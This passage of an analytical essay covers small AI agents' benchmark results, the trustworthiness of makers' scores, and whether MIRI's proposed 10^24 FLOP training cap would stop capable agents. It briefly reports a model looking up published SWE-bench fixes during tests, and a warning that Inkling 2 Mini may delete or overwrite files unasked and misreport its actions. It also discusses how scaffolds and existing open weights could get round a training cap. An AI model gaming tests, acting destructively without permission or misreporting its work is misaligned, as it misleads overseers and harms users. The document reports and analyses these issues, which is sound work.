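Between April and August, the score of Qwen's 27-billion-parameter model rose from 63.9% to 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified and from 48.8% to 64.8% on WebArena-Verified, which tests the use of websites. All the figures come from Qwen's model card, so they show how one company's models improved in its own tests.

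The new model scored lower on a longer job. In RecreationBench, Qwen's in-house test, an agent has to rebuild an existing desktop, phone or web application. The score rose from 29.8 to 47.1, but the new model still seems to fail at much of the work.

### How far to trust the makers' scores

Independent measurements of these small models are scarce. kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers, gives both Inkling 2 Mini and Qwen3.8-27B a score of 20 on its general intelligence index. The makers' own DeepSWE scores put Inkling six points ahead. The index covers more than coding, so the results don't conflict, but the tie is a reason not to read much into a six-point lead in the companies' own scores. Inkling generated about 38% more tokens than Qwen's model but needed less than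 half the computation.

The best independent evidence that few active parameters can be enough comes from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which Poolside lists as having 13 billion active parameters out of 284 billion. Vals AI measured its score on SWE-bench Verified at 88.8% using mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold not tuned to the model. No comparable evidence supports the figures for models that fit on a laptop.

Scaffolds explain some of the differences between companies' results. Poolside ran Laguna S 2.1 in its own scaffold, pool, and compared it with each competitor's highest published result, whatever the set-up. Poolside admits that the model is still too closely tuned to pool in some cases and can stray from the required format when another scaffold defines tools slightly differently. Qwen used Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, for SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE.

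Developers can also train a model for a scaffold deliberately. The *mini-coder* models are Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 400,000 runs that a 30-billion-parameter model had made in mini-SWE-agent, the scaffold in which Wang and Huang's small Qwen models usually failed because of format errors. Fine-tuning on successful examples of the required format is an obvious remedy, but a high score from such a model would be weak evidence of how well it would do in an unfamiliar scaffold.

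Models can also cheat. While training Laguna S 2.1, Poolside found that the model searched online for the published fix in more than half of its attempts at SWE-bench tasks. A small change to the prompt brought the rate below 2%. On a test of writing whole code repositories, Qwen blocked commands that would have downloaded the target repository. A company without such precautions could report a much higher score for the same model.

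Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a much more expensive model, on coding-agent tests. Qwen3.8-27B leads on SWE-bench Pro, 61.7% to 53.4%, and on an in-house benchmark. It trails on Terminal-Bench, 73.0% to 78.2%, and on writing whole repositories, 42.3% to 47.6%. The SWE-bench Pro comparison is not fair, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models but used Anthropic's published score for Opus.

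Users disagreed on the Qwen model's discussion page about whether its scores reflect ordinary use. One called the model "bench maxed" because Qwen had set the default reasoning effort to its highest level, which makes the model think for a very long time. Others replied that Opus had also run at maximum effort, and one described the first twelve hours with the model as life-changing. Long thinking is a legitimate way to make a small model more capable, but it offsets some of the savings from using a small model. Reducing it doesn't always save time, since Qwen warns that lower effort can lead to more failures and retries on agent tasks.

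*Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026) describes how Microsoft compressed Qwen3.8-27B to about 18 GB so that it fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. On such a card, the context window holds up to 64,000 tokens, a quarter of the window Qwen used for its main coding tests. Microsoft repeats Qwen's scores without publishing new ones for the compressed version. Wang and Huang's tests suggest that compression to 4 or 5 bits per weight does little harm, but they used a smaller model and easier tasks.

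Small models can often work as agents, but some still get stuck in loops, as agents did in 2023, and cannot yet be left unsupervised with anything valuable. Thinking Machines warns that Inkling 2 Mini, when used as an agent, may delete or overwrite files without asking, misreport what it has done and get stuck in loops, especially when debugging. The company recommends running it in an isolated environment, requiring human confirmation before anything irreversible, and limiting its steps and output.

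### Whether small models are enough

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* makes the general case for using small models in agents. It defines a small model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. That size limit has since risen, as Qwen3.8-27B runs on a gaming graphics card and Inkling 2 Mini on a Mac with 32 GB of memory. Part of the progress of small agents therefore comes from desktop computers being able to run larger models.

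The argument rests on how agents use models. A scaffold restricts a general-purpose model to a narrow set of prompts and tools, so most of the model's range goes unused. It also needs every reply in one exact format, which developers can teach a small model cheaply. The NVIDIA researchers estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They propose a gradual conversion of existing agents:

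1. Record the calls that an agent makes to its large model, and remove private data.
2. Group the calls into recurring kinds, such as summarising a document or extracting a date.
3. Choose a small model for each kind and fine-tune it on the recorded examples, of which 10,000 to 100,000 are usually enough.
4. Send those calls to the small models, and retrain them as use changes.

The main objection is that a larger model of the same generation will always understand language better, even on a narrow task. The researchers answer that fine-tuning and extra running time can close the gap. They add that studies of scaling usually hold the architecture fixed, although small models may do better with a different one. They also argue that deep understanding matters little once an agent has split its work into simple parts. A second objection is that large shared data centres may still be cheaper,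 because they keep hardware busy and spare each customer the cost of running its own. The researchers accept that this is unsettled and depends on the case.

The results of 2026 support the first half of their case better than the second. Small models now make valid calls, repair ordinary bugs and operate desktop programs at rates that no model of any size reached in 2023. On broader work they still fail more often than they succeed. Qwen3.8-27B completed 20.4% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam on a single attempt and scored 33.4 on JobBench, a test of professional tasks. Small models are also inconsistent. On Claw-Eval, a general test of agents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 68.7 but passed only 50.0% of tasks on all three attempts. Gemma 4 26B-A4B averaged 58.8 and passed 28.0% on all three. The best commercial models also keep a clear lead on hard coding tasks. In Poolside's comparison, GPT-5.6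 Luna scored 67.0% on DeepSWE and Laguna S 2.1 scored 40.4%.

The argument's weakest point is its claim that an agent will already have broken the work into simple parts, because someone or something has to do that. In one of the two designs the NVIDIA researchers describe, ordinary code controls the whole process, so a programmer has planned the work in advance. In the other, a large model directs the work and small models carry out parts of it. Even if a small model can handle nine calls in ten in the second design, the agent will still fail without a larger model for the tenth.

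## A training cap of 10^24 FLOP and the agents beneath it

Small models can now do much of an agent's work, and developers can train them with relatively little computation. This is a problem for proposals to ban large training runs, the most detailed of which would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, which failed in the agent loops of 2023, took about 20 times that much to train, while several recent models with around 3 billion active parameters took less than the limit. A cap at this level would therefore not prevent working agents in general, but it might still limit how capable they become.

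### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition of states, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The proposal comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that considers superintelligent AI an extinction risk. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, gives the same training limits as the original draft of November 2025.

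| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Above 10²² FLOP | The developer submits code, data and planned compute, and inspectors from the US and China must approve the run |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Post-training is any training after a model's initial, general training. The draft also counts as post-training all further training of models that existed before the agreement. Monitored runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

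To make the limits enforceable, the draft requires owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

The draft also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train models outside monitored facilities, and more efficient chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

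*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes 10²⁴ as roughly the size of ChatGPT and would allow larger runs only inside one international research institution. A much looser proposal sets the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP and adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. This second limit would hardly affect small agents, because a model with 3 billion active parameters needs about 6 billion operations per token and could produce some 17 billion tokens a second before reaching it.

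### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. If the finished model turned out to be dangerous, it might be too late to contain it. A developer can, however, calculate the training FLOP in advance.

In a post about the thresholds, MIRI admits that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Scaling laws relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but a forecaster would still have to work out what a given error means for real-world abilities. The laws also assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

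MIRI argues that this uncertainty is a reason for a low limit, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. It set the cap slightly below the training compute of some strong 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI assumes the agreement will take effect in one or two years, and part of the margin allows for progress before then. It describes the remaining risk as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available then.

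The cap could be too high or too low. One commenter on the post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for a superintelligence. That is about 27 hours on a single H100, which no government could realistically police. Another commenter warns that critics will call the cap extreme, because California's SB 53 does not treat a model as "frontier" until 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI accepts that larger runs are easier to detect because they need far more chips, but gives this less weight than safety.

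### The training compute of small agents

The 6*ND* rule gives a rough figure for a small model. With 3 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, about what Poolside reports for Laguna XS.2, the calculation is

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna XS.2 | 3B | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 54% |
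| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.3B | 36 trillion | 7.1 × 10²³ | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.6B | not published | about 5 × 10²³ | about 50% |
| GPT-4 | not published | not published | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times |

The parameter and token counts come from the models' makers. OpenAI has not published a token count for gpt-oss-20b, but it says the model took almost ten times fewer chip-hours to train than gpt-oss-120b. Scher and colleagues estimate that the larger model took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the smaller one took roughly a tenth of that. The GPT-4 figure is an estimate from outside OpenAI.

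GPT-4 therefore took about 37 times as much training compute as Laguna XS.2. The costs differ by a similar factor. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, while MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost around $1 million.

Some models that people call small would be illegal. The rule also gives how many tokens a model of a given size could train on before reaching 10²⁴ FLOP.

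| Active parameters | Example | Most training tokens under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56 trillion |
| 8B | Laguna S 2.1 | 21 trillion |
| 13B | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 13 trillion |
| 27B | Qwen3.8-27B | 6 trillion |

If Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for its later models, as it did for Qwen3, then training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the cap. The dense Qwen3.8-27B would be at almost six times the cap, although it fits on a gaming graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the small-model agent with the best independent score, would also exceed the cap if trained on that many tokens. The strongest evidence that a model under the cap can repair software is therefore Alibaba's own score of 73.4% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A cap would give developers a reason to build more models with many total parameters but few active ones.

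All of these models would still take well over 10²² FLOP to train, the level at which monitoring starts. Under MIRI's draft, a developer could not train one from scratch without approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. A run the size of Laguna XS.2's would also take about 13 months on 16 H100s.

### Teachers, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The 6*ND* rule covers one pass of training over a fixed amount of text, so it misses some of the computation behind a modern small model. It leaves out the computation used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, any use of larger models to write or select training text, and the many experiments a developer may run before the final version.

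Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and large searches over training settings if these update parameters. So a developer could not avoid the cap by moving most of the training into a later stage. The draft is less clear about how inspectors should add up several runs on the same model, because its introduction refers to total training FLOP, but Articles II and IV apply the limits to each run.

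Running a teacher model does not change its parameters, so the definition does not appear to count that computation towards the student's total. Writing the data takes relatively little computation. A teacher with 37 billion active parameters, as many as DeepSeek-V3, would need only about 7 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens. Training the teacher takes far more. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times the total for Laguna XS.2. Some of the ability of a model under the cap may therefore come from a training run that the cap would have banned.

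Inspectors would have some control over this, because they could refuse a run that relied on an unapproved way of generating data. The draft lists data generation among the methods used to create advanced models, and developers must hand over all the training data for a monitored run. But people could still use teacher models from before the agreement.

### The argument from a floor to a cap

MIRI does not claim that its cap would prevent all working agents. Someone who wanted to use a cap for that purpose would need an argument like this:

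1. An agent needs a base model above some level of ability to do the tasks that cause concern.
2. Developers cannot reach that level with less than 10²⁴ FLOP of training.
3. Better scaffolds and more running time cannot make up for the missing training.
4. Nobody can simply use a stronger model that already exists.
5. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore prevents agents that can do those tasks.

The first premise is the most plausible, because the weakest models fail even at simple jobs and every task that matters must require some ability from the model. The other three are much harder to defend.

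### A floor that moves as training improves

A model's ability depends on its training data and methods as well as its training compute, so the minimum ability an agent needs does not correspond to a fixed number of FLOP. GPT-4 failed as an agent in 2023, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which was probably trained with far less compute, completes most bug repairs. Better scaffolds probably explain only part of the difference.

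Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. MIRI added in its post that more recent data seemed to show a much faster fall, and the highest current estimates are around a factor of 60 a year. A fixed cap would last far less time at the higher rates.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a requirement of 10²⁵ FLOP to fall to 10²⁴ | What 10²⁴ FLOP in two years could match today |
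|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 60 times | 7 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The small agents allow a rough check. If Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (April 2026) was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it used about 31 times less training compute than GPT-4 (March 2023), which is a drop of about 3 times a year. The newer model is a much better agent, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 on this kind of work probably fell faster. One pair of models isn't enough to estimate how much faster, especially since the scaffolds changed too.

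The highest estimates may overstate how much developers could reduce training compute under a cap. They compare the first model to reach a level of ability with later models that reach it using less compute. If the later developers trained on the first model's outputs, part of the reduction depends on someone having trained a large model. A ban on new large models would remove that source of progress only gradually, because developers could still get more useful training data from the existing ones.

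### What scaffolds are worth in training compute

To judge whether software can make up for missing training, it helps to express both in the same unit. Davidson and colleagues do this with the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model with training compute *C* reaches a certain score with an improvement such as a scaffold. If a model without the improvement would need training compute *C*′ to reach the same score, the gain is

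*C*′ / *C*

For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of maths and factual knowledge. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so tool use helped on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools added about 0.1% to its training compute.

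Most of the improvements they examined were worth more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times.

| Improvement | Gain in training compute | Where measured | Cost of running, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | more than 9 times | many benchmarks | 10 times |
| A tree-search agent (LATS) | more than 10 times | short programming tasks | about 80 times |
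| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | more than 26 times | maths | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | about 10 times | a range of benchmarks | no increase |

A 20-fold gain would raise a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to the level of one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimated training compute of GPT-4. If gains of this size applied to long agent tasks, a cap would be much less restrictive than it looks.

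There are good reasons to doubt that they do. Davidson and colleagues calculated the gains from other researchers' results and are not highly confident in any single figure. Many of the gains apply to one narrow area, whereas more training usually helps with a wide range of tasks. The tree-search result comes from short programs with tests, which suit repeated attempts best. Some improvements also work only on models that are already large enough. The self-improving scaffold, for example, helped GPT-4 but made GPT-3.5 worse. Nobody can simply multiply the gains together, and Davidson and colleagues say their combined size is unclear.

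It is therefore unsafe to assume that a scaffold cannot make up for a factor of 5 or 10 in training compute on tasks with a reliable check, though the evidence does not establish that it can make up for any shortfall, however large.

MIRI's draft would do little to stop people from using such improvements. Fine-tuning counts as training, but Davidson and colleagues found that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. For a model at the cap, 1% is 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts. The draft does not count changing a prompt as a training method because it does not alter the model's parameters, and the same reasoning would exempt a scaffold. The notes to the draft's article on research say that a ban would have to cover advances in the algorithms used to run models. The technical body might therefore restrict research on new scaffolds, but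 people would still know how to build the existing ones.

Running time would also be hard to limit. A cluster of 16 H100s, which its owner would not have to report, could generate about 260,000 tokens a second with a model of 3 billion active parameters, even at a tenth of the chips' full speed. That is more than 200,000 agent runs of 100,000 tokens each in a day. With a good verifier, that is plenty for a task on which the agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts.

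Governments could also try to cap the computation used to run agents, but Osogami gives several reasons this would be difficult. Researchers know less about how ability grows with running time than with training. Several people can run the same agent separately, each below the limit, and one of them may succeed. An agent can also store its results for another agent to use later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins.

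### Models that people already have

A cap on training does not remove models already trained. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of their developers had released the weights, the parameters needed to run a model. The draft accepts that governments could not stop people from using these models and tries only to prevent large changes to them. Several stronger open models have appeared since, and anyone with suitable hardware could keep running them as agents.

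The limit on changes still allows a lot of reinforcement learning on small models. Each token takes about eight operations per active parameter, two to generate it and six to learn from it. For a model with 3 billion active parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 42 million runs of 100,000 tokens, or 50 attempts at each of the 800,000 tasks that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next. Even without any monitoring, a developer could run about five attempts at each task.

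Imitation takes even less compute. If each run averages 100,000 tokens, fine-tuning the 4-billion-parameter *mini-coder* model on its 400,000 recorded runs would take about 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which monitoring starts. Someone could therefore turn many released models into better agents without permission, as long as the models already had most of the necessary skills.

The limit is tighter for the largest models. For a model with 37 billion active parameters, 10²³ FLOP would allow about 3.4 million such runs. That might still be enough to improve the model considerably, but a large company could otherwise afford far more.

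Miotti's 2023 draft treaty is stricter about existing models. It would ban possessing and using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP as well as developing them. This would meet the objection in principle, but people have already copied the weights of open models onto private computers worldwide. Enforcing the ban would require searches far more intrusive than the monitoring of large data centres.

### What defenders of a cap can reply

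The main reply is that the cap is meant to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which MIRI describes as its priority. MIRI hopes that the danger lies somewhere above the best existing models, and it recommends a limit below the 2025 frontier only because it does not know how far above. The draft would deliberately let people keep using services such as ChatGPT. An agent that repairs bugs or fills in forms therefore doesn't show that the cap has failed, even if its model took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

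This is a good answer to the objection that small agents exist, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the cap would prevent them, so the argument from a capability floor to a training cap still fails. It also leaves open whether many copies of a permitted agent could do something dangerous together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, writing that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with much more invasive measures.

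Defenders can also reply that the draft would stop the floor from falling, because it restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues consider the research restrictions essential. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, the size limit for unmonitored clusters has to fall at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would drop below a single chip in about two and a half years, or in about eight months if the yearly factor were 60. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which MIRI considers undesirable and perhaps impossible. A single advance could also lower the compute needed suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2.

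They think the research limits are enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills. Governments could interview them, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. The technical body could also lower the thresholds, and in an emergency its director could lower them immediately for 30 days. Miotti's draft likewise provides for yearly reviews, and it mentions new prompting techniques as one reason dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

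But research limits would not stop developers from applying what they already know. Much of the recent improvement in small agents seems to come from practice on more tasks with checkable results. That method is no longer new, so it could be on the approved list, and a developer might describe a software-repair agent as a permitted application. The floor could keep falling for some time after research stopped, though probably more slowly. Nobody knows how far it would fall, because nobody has tested how good an agent a developer can make with 10²⁴ FLOP and today's methods.

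A third reply is that a cap may limit how long and difficult a task an agent can complete. Small agents still trail the best commercial models on hard coding tasks, and extra attempts help least on hard problems. Errors also compound as tasks get longer. If the dangerous tasks take weeks or months and have no quick way to check the result, a capped model might fail at all of them, whatever the scaffold.

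This is the most promising case for a cap, but the evidence for it is indirect. The best commercial models differ from small ones in their training methods as well as their compute, and their makers do not publish the figures needed to separate the two effects. Someone may also find a way to divide a long project into short steps that a small model can do and a program can check. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that their plan relies on large training runs remaining the main route to more capable AI, and they see the rise of models that reason for longer before answering as an early sign that this may be changing. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but less likely to work the longer governments wait.
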